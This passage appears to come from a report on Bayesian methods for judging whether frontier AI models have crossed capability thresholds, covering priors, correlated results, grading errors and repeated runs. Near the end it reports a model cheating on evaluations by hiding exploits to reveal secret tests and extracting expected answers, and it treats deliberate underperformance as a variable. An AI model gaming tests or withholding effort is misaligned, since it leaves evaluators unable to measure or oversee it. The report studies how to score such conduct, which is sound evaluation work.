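1. Agree on what counts as having the sub-skill and what counts as passing.
2. Have each expert answer both questions privately and give reasons.
3. Ask how sure each expert is, either as a range or as the number of real cases that the estimate is worth.
4. Let the experts compare their reasons and revise their answers privately.
5. Convert the answers into probability distributions.

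The last step converts an estimate $m$, given the weight of $n$ observations, into a Beta$(mn,(1-m)n)$ prior. If an expert expects 70 of 100 people who have the sub-skill to pass the task, and gives this estimate the weight of ten observations, the prior is Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.14. If six people who have the sub-skill then attempt the task and only two pass, the distribution becomes Beta(9, 7), with a mean of 0.56. If the evaluators had given the expert's estimate the weight of 50 observations, the mean would have fallen only to 0.66.

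For tasks with many sub-skills, experts can set the slopes and difficulties of a DiBello model instead. The evaluators can then show the experts the resulting table and ask whether any of the pass rates look wrong.

Experts will often disagree most about false-positive rates. In a constructed example, a model has a prior probability of 0.30 of having the sub-skill, the true-positive rate is 0.70, and the model passes the task.

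| Source of the false-positive rate | Rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.02 | 35 | 0.94 |
| Expert B | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.60 |
| Equal weights | 0.11 | 6.4 | 0.73 |
| Three times the weight for A | 0.065 | 10.8 | 0.82 |

Evaluators could first ask both experts to predict something with a known answer, such as how often older models passed existing tasks, and then give more weight to the more accurate expert. Skill at predicting older models may not carry over to a new one, though. Publishing the posterior under each expert's figures, as well as the average, would let readers see that the disagreement matters.

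Simulations by Liu, Xu and Gu show how the weight on a prior matters when data are scarce. They gave the algorithm a provisional Q-matrix in which about 5% of the entries were wrong. In the hard case, with 30 skills and 1,000 questions, they tested confidence levels of 0.6 and 0.9 in this matrix. With 500 models, the higher confidence increased the share of questions with entirely correct entries from 86% to 97%. With 3,000 models, the share was practically 100% at both levels. The stronger prior helped because the provisional matrix was mostly right. A small sample would have done little to correct a strong prior that was mostly wrong, and evaluators of frontier models have very small samples.

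Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees to divide 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most for each of their main work activities. They counted each respondent as roughly one observation, so activities with few respondents, such as coding with about 20, had wider ranges. This weighting is simple, but it overstates the evidence if respondents share the same misconceptions.

Their results also show that such judgements can mislead in two ways. First, the employees rated how important an ability was rather than what level of it was needed. Every question in the benchmark set needed language, for example, but 97% needed only level 1 or 2. Second, the employees rarely chose abilities such as spatial reasoning, perhaps because people use them without noticing. Security experts could overlook a required sub-skill for the same reason.

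### Related models and new models

A sample of thousands of models contains much less evidence than the same number of independent models would, because many are variants of the same few originals. Arda and colleagues found 81 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in their data. If one model passes a task because the solution was in its training data, related models will probably pass too.

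Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. For $n$ models in families of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the results of two members of the same family, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, with five families of 20 and a correlation of 0.5 between results within each family, the 100 results give only about as much information as 9.5 independent ones. If 80 of the models pass, the standard error of the pass rate is 0.13, compared with 0.04 if the results were independent.

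Experts have the same problem if they have all worked with the same few models. In the demand-based method, a shared intercept depends on which systems are analysed, and the six systems in the workplace study came from only two developers.

Links between skills may also differ between model families, as Mislevy warned they might between school curricula. In each of five families, including Llama and Qwen, Arda and colleagues looked for pairs of skills where models that had mastered one had usually mastered the other, but not the reverse. When they compared any two families, only 9% to 31% of the links found in either appeared in both. Some of the difference may be noise, since many links also disappeared when they changed the cutoff for mastery.

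The next frontier model may also be unlike any that evaluators have used for calibration. The strongest model in the SkillEval data, judged by the training questions, was calme-3.2-instruct-78b, which got 62% of the held-out questions right. The 200 "new" models came from the same collection as the rest, so SkillEval's success with them doesn't show that its numbers would hold for a much stronger system.

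New kinds of task are also a problem. When Arda and colleagues left two benchmarks out of the training data, the AUC on those benchmarks was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. This was partly because leaving them out meant the training data had no questions for 15 of the 100 skills.

Greater general ability could raise a task's pass rate both for models that have the sub-skill it tests and for models that lack it. A stronger model makes fewer slips on tasks it can do, and it may also find more ways around a sub-skill it lacks. Suppose that a task had a true-positive rate of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 for older models, but that the rates for the new generation are 0.90 and 0.30 (constructed figures). With a prior of 0.30, the old rates give a posterior of 0.84 after a pass and 0.15 after a fail, while the correct values are 0.56 and 0.06. Evaluators who used the old rates would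 overestimate the probability that the new model has the sub-skill, whether it passed or failed.

Evaluators can allow for both problems by giving old results less weight. If 105 of 130 earlier models with a sub-skill passed a task, evaluators might count each result as a tenth of an observation. With a uniform prior, this increases the standard deviation of the true-positive rate from 0.03 to 0.11, but the estimate changes only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.77. Discounting adds uncertainty to the old rate but doesn't show what the rate is for new systems. To estimate that, evaluators need results from new systems that they know, from other evidence, to have the sub-skill.

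## From scored tasks to the probability that a threshold is crossed

Once evaluators have a prior and the task rates, they can calculate the probability of a crossing by hand, at least for a small network. In this constructed example, a threshold for automated AI research requires two sub-skills. Sub-skill A is building project-sized software, and sub-skill B is designing and interpreting experiments. Before testing, the evaluators give the four possible combinations these probabilities:

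| Sub-skills the system has | Prior |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.30 |
| Only A | 0.30 |
| Only B | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0.36 |

The system therefore has A with probability 0.60 and B with probability 0.34. The probability that it has B is 0.50 if it has A and 0.10 if it does not.

The system attempts ten tasks once each and passes six. Some tasks need only sub-skill A, some only sub-skill B, and some both. For tasks that need both, the false-positive rate applies to any system that lacks at least one of them.

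| Tasks | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tasks | 0.85 | 0.15 | 3 of 4 |
| B tasks | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 of 3 |
| Combined tasks | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1 of 3 |

### Multiplying the prior by the results

The evaluators first work out how probable each set of results is with and without the required sub-skills. Each pass contributes the pass rate, and each fail contributes one minus the pass rate:

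$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A tasks:}\quad & 0.85^3\times 0.15=0.0921 \text{ with A}, && 0.15^3\times 0.85=0.00287 \text{ without}\\
\text{B tasks:}\quad & 0.80^2\times 0.20=0.128 \text{ with B}, && 0.20^2\times 0.80=0.032 \text{ without}\\
\text{Combined:}\quad & 0.75\times 0.25^2=0.0469 \text{ with both}, && 0.10\times 0.90^2=0.0810 \text{ otherwise}
\end{aligned}$$

They then multiply each prior by the three numbers that apply to that combination, and divide each product by the sum of all four.

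| Sub-skills | Prior × A tasks × B tasks × combined tasks | Product, in millionths | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.30 × 0.0921 × 0.128 × 0.0469 | 165.8 | 0.687 |
| Only A | 0.30 × 0.0921 × 0.032 × 0.0810 | 71.6 | 0.297 |
| Only B | 0.04 × 0.00287 × 0.128 × 0.0810 | 1.2 | 0.005 |
| Neither | 0.36 × 0.00287 × 0.032 × 0.0810 | 2.7 | 0.011 |

The probability that the system has crossed the threshold is 0.69. Adding the rows that include each sub-skill gives a probability of 0.98 for A and 0.69 for B. The probabilities for B and for the threshold are almost equal because the system is very unlikely to have B without A.

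Without the combined tasks, the probability that the threshold is crossed would have been 0.79. The one pass on a combined task is strong evidence of a crossing, with a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.10 = 7.5. But each of the two fails has a likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.90 = 0.28, so the combined ratio for all three results is 0.58. A system with both sub-skills would pass about two of these three tasks on average, so a single pass is weak evidence against a crossing.

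The result is very sensitive to these three tasks. The probability that the threshold is crossed would be 0.08 with no passes on them and 0.98 with two. A single scoring error on one of them, in either direction, would have changed the evaluators' conclusion.

### Joint and separate probabilities

Evaluators who test each sub-skill separately can multiply the two probabilities only if having A makes no difference to the chance of having B. In the prior, multiplying would give 0.60 × 0.34 = 0.20 for the threshold, when the correct figure is 0.30.

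After the results, multiplying gives 0.98 × 0.69 = 0.68, which is almost right. This is because A is now nearly certain. If two sub-skills have probabilities $a$ and $b$, the probability of having both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

Before the tests, these limits are 0 and 0.34, so we can infer very little about the threshold from the separate probabilities. After the tests, the limits are about 0.68 and 0.69. For the student in the fractions study, neither of the doubtful skills was close to certain, and multiplying the separate probabilities gave a noticeably wrong answer.

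Wrongly assuming independence at the start also changes the final probability. If the evaluators had kept the separate priors of 0.60 and 0.34 but treated A and B as unrelated, the same ten results would have given a threshold probability of 0.53 instead of 0.69.

### How much the prior matters

The evaluators assumed that half of all systems with A also have B. In the next table, only that assumption changes, and the priors for "only B" and "neither" stay the same.

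| Prior probability of B, given A | Prior for the threshold | Posterior for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.94 |

Two teams could therefore agree about every task and every score and still give probabilities of 0.20 and 0.69. Both would be almost certain that the system has A, but they would disagree about whether it also has B. The ten results provide little evidence about B, because they are only 2.3 times as probable for a system with both sub-skills as for a system with only A. The A tasks don't help distinguish these two kinds of system, because both would do equally well on them.

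More evidence would bring the two teams' probabilities closer together. If the system passed one more combined task, the first team's probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.65 and the second's from 0.69 to 0.94.

### What could justify a prior

In the fractions study, the prior came from a population of similar students. Evaluators of a frontier model have no such population, but they may know how a few recent models performed on similar work.

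Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

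The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model usage budget. The main runs used Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A repeat on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

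This is a good reason to think that "only A" is much more probable than "only B", but it is weaker evidence about the probability of B given A. Suppose the evaluators start by treating every possible share of systems with A that also have B as equally probable, then count the two models as systems that have A and lack B. The estimated share is then 1/4, which gives a threshold probability of 0.43 in the constructed example.

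This estimate may be too low because the next model will probably be stronger than these two. Writing a paper good enough for a top conference may also require more than the ability to design and interpret experiments. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

Evidence from actual use could also inform a prior. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic investigated in 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. An evaluator should take such a case into account when setting a prior for cybersecurity sub-skills. But investigators are more likely to discover and describe campaigns that had some success, so published cases don't show how often AI systems fail at the same work.

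Jackson and colleagues also propose Bayesian networks, but for AI risk thresholds rather than capability thresholds. Their networks would combine test results with evidence about attackers and defences to estimate how much AI increases the risk from, for example, phishing. The probability that a system has reached a capability level could be one input to such a network.

A prior that evaluators choose as neutral about ability, for lack of relevant evidence, may still make one side of a threshold more likely than the other. To score a single system, Prunty and colleagues give every ability the same normal prior, with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. They chose it to cover the range of their scale without strongly favouring any part of it. Before the system has answered any questions, this prior gives a probability of 0.89 that an ability is above level 2, but only 0.11 that it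 is above level 4. For a threshold that requires two abilities above level 4, the probability is about 0.01 if the abilities are independent in the prior.

Evaluators should fix the prior before they see the results, whatever they base it on. They also have to avoid counting evidence twice. If they set a high prior for A because of an early version of the model's score on the A tasks, they can't treat the final version's score on the same tasks as entirely new evidence.

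### Reporting the evidence beside the posterior

A reader who disagrees with the prior can't do much with a posterior of 0.69 alone. Likelihood ratios solve this problem, because they describe the results without the prior. In *Evidence and Inference in Educational Assessment* (1996), Mislevy notes that, once an event has occurred, probability theory lets us compare how plausible any two explanations of it are. In the constructed example, there are four explanations, and the evaluators could publish how probable the results are under each one compared with a system that has neither sub-skill:

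| Sub-skills | Relative probability of the ten results |
|---|---|
| Both | 74 |
| Only A | 32 |
| Only B | 4 |
| Neither | 1 |

Readers can multiply these four numbers by their own priors and divide each product by their total to get their own posterior. Mislevy points out that a criminal trial separates the jury from the detective who gathered the evidence, which makes the verdict more credible. Publishing the ratios would allow a similar separation, since a regulator could use a developer's test results without accepting the developer's prior.

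A single likelihood ratio for the threshold would be less useful, because "hasn't crossed" covers three combinations and the ratio depends on the prior probability of each. With the original prior, the results are 5.1 times as probable if the system has crossed the threshold as if it hasn't. If the prior probability of B given A is 0.10 instead, the same results give a ratio of 3.9.

Evaluators can also show how much each group of tasks contributed. Almond, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Debugging the Evidence Chain*, use the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

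$$W(H:E)=\log\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis, such as a threshold crossing, and $E$ is the evidence. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. A balance sheet is a table of these weights in the order the evidence arrived. Here is one for the constructed example, with logarithms to base 10.

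| Evidence | Threshold probability afterwards | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | | |
| A tasks, 3 of 4 | 0.49 | 2.2 | 0.35 |
| B tasks, 2 of 3 | 0.79 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| Combined tasks, 1 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.58 | −0.24 |
| Total | | 5.1 | 0.71 |

The order of the tasks can change their separate weights but not the total. If the evaluators had entered the B tasks first, the A tasks would have had a weight of 0.41 instead of 0.35, because strong software skills matter more to the threshold when there is already evidence of B.

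Almond and colleagues used balance sheets to find faults in an educational physics game, where each level was a task. For one student, two levels had weights of about 80 and 78, while no other level had a weight above 36. The researchers watched recordings of the student's play and found that the student had mostly exploited the game by drawing large random objects. One of the two levels already contained a partly built pendulum, so the software credited the student with using a pendulum to solve it. The researchers decided to replace that level with one in which players had to draw the device themselves.

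In an AI evaluation, a pass with an unusually large weight would similarly be a good reason to read the full record of what the model did.

### When uncertain rates don't matter

The example so far treats the task rates as exact, but evaluators usually have only estimates. Some of the uncertainty in these estimates does not affect the posterior.

Suppose a task's true-positive rate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.5. A system with the sub-skill then passes with probability 0.65, the average of the two. Only this average matters for a single attempt, so an expert's estimate of 0.70 has the same effect whether it is based on ten cases or a thousand.

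This also holds for several tasks, if each task gets one attempt and the errors in their rates are independent. Independence here means that discovering an error in one task's rate would tell the evaluators nothing about the others. For two tasks with uncertain rates $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the probability that a system with the sub-skill passes both is then

$$E[\pi_1\pi_2]=E[\pi_1]\,E[\pi_2]$$

where $E$ means the average over the possible values. Evaluators can therefore put the average rates into the network and get the correct posterior. If they run the same task several times, an error in its rate affects every run, and the average is no longer enough.

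The calculation needs to average the pass rates rather than the slopes and difficulties used to compute them. In a hypothetical example, a system has an ability of 2, and a task with a slope of 1 is equally likely to have a difficulty of 0 or 2. On the logistic curve from the DiBello models, the system's chance of passing is 0.97 if the difficulty is 0 and 0.50 if it is 2, so the average is 0.73. Using the average difficulty of 1 would give 0.85 instead.

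Mislevy, Wingersky and Sheehan (1994), in *Dealing with Uncertainty about Item Parameters*, measured how much this matters. They used 19 mathematics questions from an American national assessment and only 100 students, so their estimates for the questions were quite uncertain. They compared the standard deviations of the students' estimated abilities under three methods:

| Treatment of the question parameters | Average standard deviation of ability | Understatement |
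|---|---|---|
| Full uncertainty, including links between questions | 0.459 | |
| Averaged pass rates for each question | 0.442 | 3.6% |
| Single best estimates, treated as exact | 0.411 | 10.3% |

The ability estimates hardly changed, but averaging recovered about 60% of the variance that the best estimates left out. The remaining understatement came from errors that several questions shared, because the researchers had estimated all 19 questions from the same students. They suggest estimating the questions on separate groups of students, which makes the errors independent. AI evaluators could do the same for existing tasks, since public leaderboards include thousands of models, though separate groups would still contain related models.

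### Errors that all the tasks share

When the same error affects every task, it doesn't cancel out. Such an error can arise if evaluators take all their rates from an older generation of models, or ask a single group of experts who are too optimistic about every task.

In another constructed case, a system passes 6 of 10 tasks that test the same sub-skill. The false-positive rate is 0.2. The true-positive rate is either 0.8 for all ten tasks or 0.5 for all ten, with equal probability. The correct likelihood ratio averages the probability of the whole set of results:

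$$\frac{\tfrac12\left(0.8^6\times 0.2^4\right)+\tfrac12\left(0.5^6\times 0.5^4\right)}{0.2^6\times 0.8^4}\approx 27$$

If the evaluators used the mean rate of 0.65 instead, they would get

$$\frac{0.65^6\times 0.35^4}{0.2^6\times 0.8^4}\approx 43$$

The second figure, 43, is higher than the ratio for either possible rate, which is 16 for a rate of 0.8 and 37 for 0.5. This is because the evaluators have assumed a rate they know to be wrong, and it happens to fit 6 passes out of 10 better than either possible rate does. The figure would be right if each task's rate were separately 0.8 or 0.5, because the ten tasks would then be a mixture of both kinds.

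With a prior of 0.30, 27 and 43 give similar posteriors, 0.92 and 0.95. Using the mean rate can matter more when the system does badly. With 3 passes out of 10, the correct posterior is 0.11, but the mean rate gives 0.04. The evaluators would be too confident that the system lacks the sub-skill, because they would overlook how much more probable the low score is if all the tasks are hard.

A network can represent the shared error as another hidden variable. Here it would have two states, "rates are 0.8" and "rates are 0.5", and arrows to all ten results. The results would then also provide evidence about the rates. If the system has the sub-skill, 6 passes out of 10 raise the probability that the true-positive rate is 0.5 from 0.50 to 0.70.

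Medical researchers have met the same problem. *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (2017) describes how Gastwirth, Johnson and Reneau analysed AIDS screening data in 1991 and concluded that the inferences weren't credible unless they knew the test's sensitivity and specificity precisely. Sensitivity is the true-positive rate, and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people test positive for a disease. If the false-positive rate is 1%, about half of those who test positive have the disease. If it is 2%, there may be no one with the disease. Testing more people wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the same false-positive rate applies to all of them.

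In the example with two sub-skills, some shared errors matter far more than others. Each row below changes one rate for a whole group of tasks.

| Change | Posterior for the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| False-positive rate of the A tasks is 0.30, not 0.15 | 0.63 |
| False-positive rate of the B tasks is 0.40, not 0.20 | 0.43 |
| False-positive rate of the combined tasks is 0.20, not 0.10 | 0.58 |
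| True-positive rate of the combined tasks is 0.50, not 0.75 | 0.85 |

Doubling the false-positive rate of the A tasks has little effect because there is so much evidence for A. B is the sub-skill in doubt, and the same change to the B tasks reduces the likelihood ratio of their results from 4 to 1.3.

The last row is the most awkward for a frontier evaluation. If the combined tasks are harder than the evaluators believed, one pass in three becomes evidence that the system has crossed the threshold. But evaluators are least likely to know the pass rate for a system with both sub-skills on these tasks, since there may be no earlier system of that kind to test. They would do better to check the combined tasks with human experts who have both sub-skills than to put the same effort into estimating the A-task rates more precisely.

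### Placing a model between known models

Evaluators can avoid defining sub-skills altogether if they only want to know how a new model compares with familiar ones. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, use six OpenAI models as anchors: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3-mini-high and o1. The six anchors divide the scale into seven intervals, from below the weakest anchor to above the strongest. The method then calculates the probability that a new model belongs in each interval:

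1. Run every anchor ten times on each of 50 questions, and record how often it answers correctly.
2. Rank the anchors by their overall success rate, which ranged from 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 82% for o1.
3. Give each interval a prior in proportion to its width on this scale.
4. For each question, assume that a model in a given interval has a pass rate halfway between those of the two neighbouring anchors.
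5. Multiply the probabilities of the new model's answers, and apply Bayes' rule.

For example, if the two anchors pass a question 30% and 70% of the time, a model between them has a 50% chance of passing it. At the ends of the scale, Xiao and colleagues add an imaginary model that fails everything and another that passes everything.

The method was tested on five other models. With all 50 questions, it placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, the most probable interval for each model still had a probability of at least 0.65. With 10 questions, the highest probability fell below 0.50. The method also separated models that simpler measures could not. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B both answered 65% of the 20 questions correctly, but their most probable intervals differed because the models had passed different questions.

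This approach needs much less preparation than a network of sub-skills, and its pass rates come from actual tests. But the prior depends on which questions the evaluators choose. Since o1 answered 82% of the questions correctly, the prior probability that a new model is better than o1 is 0.18. If o1 had answered 60% on a harder set, the same rule would give 0.40 for the same new model.

Ten runs per question also leave the pass rates uncertain. When an anchor passed all ten times, Xiao and colleagues set its pass rate to 99%, but starting from a uniform prior would give an expected pass rate of only 92%. Using 99% instead makes a failure about eight times less probable for a model that matches the anchor, so one chance failure can move a new model down the scale.

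The questions also share a source of error, because a new model has a single position within its interval and that position affects its chances on every question. Step 4 averages the neighbouring pass rates separately for each question, as if the model could be near the top of the interval on one question and near the bottom on the next. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that questions on similar subjects may not be independent and that new kinds of model may not fit the anchors' ranking.

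The ranking is a serious limitation for capability thresholds, because a system with only sub-skill A and a system with only sub-skill B might both land in the same middle interval, as they would on any single ordered scale. One of the anchors also has to be at the threshold. If experts had already agreed that one anchor only just meets a level's definition, the probability of a crossing would be the sum of the probabilities for all the intervals above that anchor. When no existing model has reached the level, the threshold lies somewhere in the top interval. That interval covers both models slightly better than the strongest anchor and models far better than it, so even a probability of 0.99 for the interval would not show whether the new model had crossed the threshold.

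## Repeated runs, scoring errors and withheld effort

Evaluators can multiply the probabilities of separate results, as in the two-sub-skill example, only if the sub-skills account for every link between those results. AI testing often breaks this condition because evaluators run one task many times, one script grades all the answers, and a system may underperform on a whole test. Evaluators usually fix this by adding a variable for whatever links the results.

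| Cause of the link | What to add to the network | Results it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs of one task | Whether the task is within the system's reach | All runs of that task |
| Several results from one setting | Familiarity with the setting, or an arrow from one result to the next | All results from that setting |
| Faulty grading | Whether the grader works | Every answer it grades |
| Earlier exposure, or cheating | Whether the system solved the task itself | One task, or a whole leaked benchmark |
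| Sensitivity to wording | Whether the wording suits the system | All runs with that wording |
| Weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance | How much of its ability the system shows | Possibly every result |

### Ten runs of one task

In a constructed example, a system passes 8 times out of 10, and each result has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. If these are ten different tasks, the likelihood ratio is $4^8/4^2=4{,}096$, which raises a prior of 0.30 to a posterior above 0.999.

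If the ten results come from runs of the same task, the evaluators have mainly learned that this system can do this task. A system without the sub-skill might have a workaround that succeeds nearly every time. To allow for this, the network needs a hidden variable, between the sub-skill and the runs, for whether the system can do the task. The rates of 0.8 and 0.2 are now the probabilities that a system with the sub-skill and one without it can do the task. Eight passes make it practically certain that this system can, so the likelihood ratio for the sub-skill is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the posterior is 0.63, which a hundred more runs would not raise.

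In practice, repeated runs of a model on the same task often give the same result. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. If each run had an independent 80% chance of success, all five results would agree on only about 33% of the problems. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes their answers less random, and many of the problems were very easy or very hard for them.

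Agents that search the web and use tools vary more between runs. For *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions rather than between runs of the same question. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, compared with a median of 0.74 in the coding study.

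The formula for related models also works for related runs. If the correlation between runs is 0.74, ten runs of one task give about as much information as 1.3 independent results. If it is 0.30, they give about as much as 2.7. Both counts are probably too low for a Bayesian network, because some of the variation between questions comes from differences in difficulty, which each task's own rates already include.

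The network also needs to separate whether a task is within a system's reach from how reliably the system passes it. In a constructed example, a system passes only 1 of 10 runs on a task, and its chance of passing a task beyond its reach is 1% per run. If systems usually pass 85% of runs on tasks within their reach, the single pass was almost certainly luck, and the likelihood ratio for the sub-skill is 0.25. If they usually pass only 10% of runs on such tasks, the same result gives a ratio of about 2.2. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counts a task as within reach if a model solves it in at least two of its runs, and measures reliability separately as the share of runs that succeed on those tasks. Repeated runs are therefore most useful when a level's definition requires reliable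 performance.

Some runs never become real attempts, for example because a tool fails. Mustahsan and colleagues recorded timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, which makes sense for judging a product but can understate a model's ability. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) analyses the genuine attempts separately but also reports results for all runs, since selecting runs by their outcome can introduce bias. If weaker systems break their tools more often, a run that fails this way is weak evidence of low ability.

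### Several results from one setting

Educational testers encountered local dependence in tasks that produce several scores. If four questions concern the same reading passage, a student who already knows the subject may do well on all four. Levy (2012), in *Psychometric Advances, Opportunities, and Challenges for Simulation-Based Assessment*, warns that ignoring this dependence can make the conclusions look more precise than they are.

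Almond, Mulder and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian Network Models for Local Dependence Among Observable Outcome Variables*, compared four ways of handling it:

1. Ignore the link.
2. Add a hidden "context" variable for knowledge specific to the task, and combine it with the tested skills by the compensatory rule.
3. Add the same variable under the inhibitor rule, as a minimum requirement.
4. Draw an arrow from each result to the next, which they call a cascade.

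Once the researchers had successfully calibrated them, all four methods led to very similar conclusions about students on simulated and real data. Ignoring the link was more stable than the second method and did not significantly reduce classification accuracy. The cascade seemed to detect links that the others missed.

This is reassuring for tasks with a few linked scores, but much less so for repeated runs. Classification accuracy depends on which state is most probable, and in the ten-run example that is mastery under both calculations. But one calculation gives mastery a probability of 0.63 and the other gives it more than 0.999, so a developer who acts only above 0.90 would act on the second result and not the first.

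The cascade suits AI tasks in which each stage depends on the one before. Suppose an agent must break into a machine, move to a second one and copy a file, but fails at the first stage. A script that records three failures would give a likelihood ratio of $(1/4)^3=0.016$ with the usual rates. The correct ratio is 0.25, because the agent could not attempt the last two stages. An arrow from each stage to the next fixes this, because the table can then give later stages a zero chance of success after an early failure, whatever the agent's sub-skills.

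Linked results can also be more informative together than separately. Levy describes two physics questions about a head-on collision between a car and a truck. In the first, they have the same weight and speed. In the second, the truck is twice as heavy and half as fast. In both, the vehicles exert equal forces on each other. A student who gets the first right but says that the truck exerts more force in the second probably believes that heavier objects push harder. The second answer alone would be weaker evidence of that belief.

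Evaluators can check for such links before adding variables. Almond and colleagues recommend testing whether two results are still associated among test-takers with the same level of skill. Sometimes the links don't affect the conclusions. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade answers, has 250 factuality items, two from each of 125 source records. Its conclusions stayed the same when the analysis treated each record, rather than each item, as the independent unit.

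### Errors in the grading

So far, a recorded pass has meant a real one. If the grader makes mistakes, the network needs another hidden variable, the true result, between the sub-skill and the recorded score. Suppose that a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of wrong ones. With rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of a recorded pass is

$$0.8\times 0.90+0.2\times 0.05=0.73$$

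for a system with the sub-skill, and

$$0.2\times 0.90+0.8\times 0.05=0.22$$

for one without it. The likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 4 to 3.3.

The same grader's errors weaken the evidence far more on a hard task. With a true-positive rate of 0.30 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, a pass should have a likelihood ratio of 30, but these errors reduce it to 5.2. Nearly all systems without the sub-skill fail the hard task, so most of their recorded passes are failures that the grader wrongly accepted. Checking the grader against 20 solutions that people have judged wrong may not be enough to rule this out. Even if the grader rejected all 20, a uniform prior gives an expected false acceptance rate of 1/22, or about 5%.

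Evaluators should not correct for grading errors if they estimated the task's rates from the same grader's scores, because those rates already include that grader's errors.

Automatic tests also make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues relied on a programming website's hidden tests, which are not exhaustive, and had no other tests to show how often these accepted a wrong program. A language model that grades answers can make errors too. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) finds that language models label text consistently but that their labels shift with the design of the labelling task. Regrading with the same instructions would therefore repeat most of the errors.

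The network should represent a fault that affects a whole test with one variable shared by all the test's results. In a constructed example, there is a 0.05 probability that the scoring script accepts everything. Three passes on different tasks then have a likelihood ratio of 9.3, compared with 64 if the script were known to work. Ten passes on ten tasks have a ratio of only 3.0, because a system with the sub-skill would normally fail about two of them, so a perfect score suggests a broken script. Eight passes out of ten keep the full ratio of 4,096 because the two failures rule out a script that accepts everything.

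### Exposure and cheating

Suppose a system has a 0.2 probability of having already seen a task's solution, and systems that have seen it pass 95% of the time. The true-positive rate then rises from 0.80 to 0.83, but the false-positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.35, so the likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 4 to 2.4. A new task that needs the same sub-skill would help, but running the same task again would not, because the system would still have seen its solution.

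Cheating during a test is harder to score, because evaluators don't see how the system would have done if it had followed the rules. METR (2026), which tests frontier models, met this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and extracted source code that contained the expected answer to another. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

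| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR reports that its own conclusions didn't change as a result.

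A Bayesian network would treat the result the system would have got without cheating as a hidden variable, and the cheating as evidence about it. The strength of that evidence depends on when the system cheats. These invented figures again use rates of 0.8 and 0.2, here as the rates at which the system could have solved the task honestly.

| When the system cheats | Likelihood ratio of a cheating run | Equivalent treatment |
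|---|---|---|
| Only on tasks it couldn't solve honestly | 0.25 | Failure |
| Three times as often on those tasks as on others | 0.54 | None of the three |
| Equally often on all tasks | 1 | Discard |
| Only on tasks it could solve honestly | 4 | Success |

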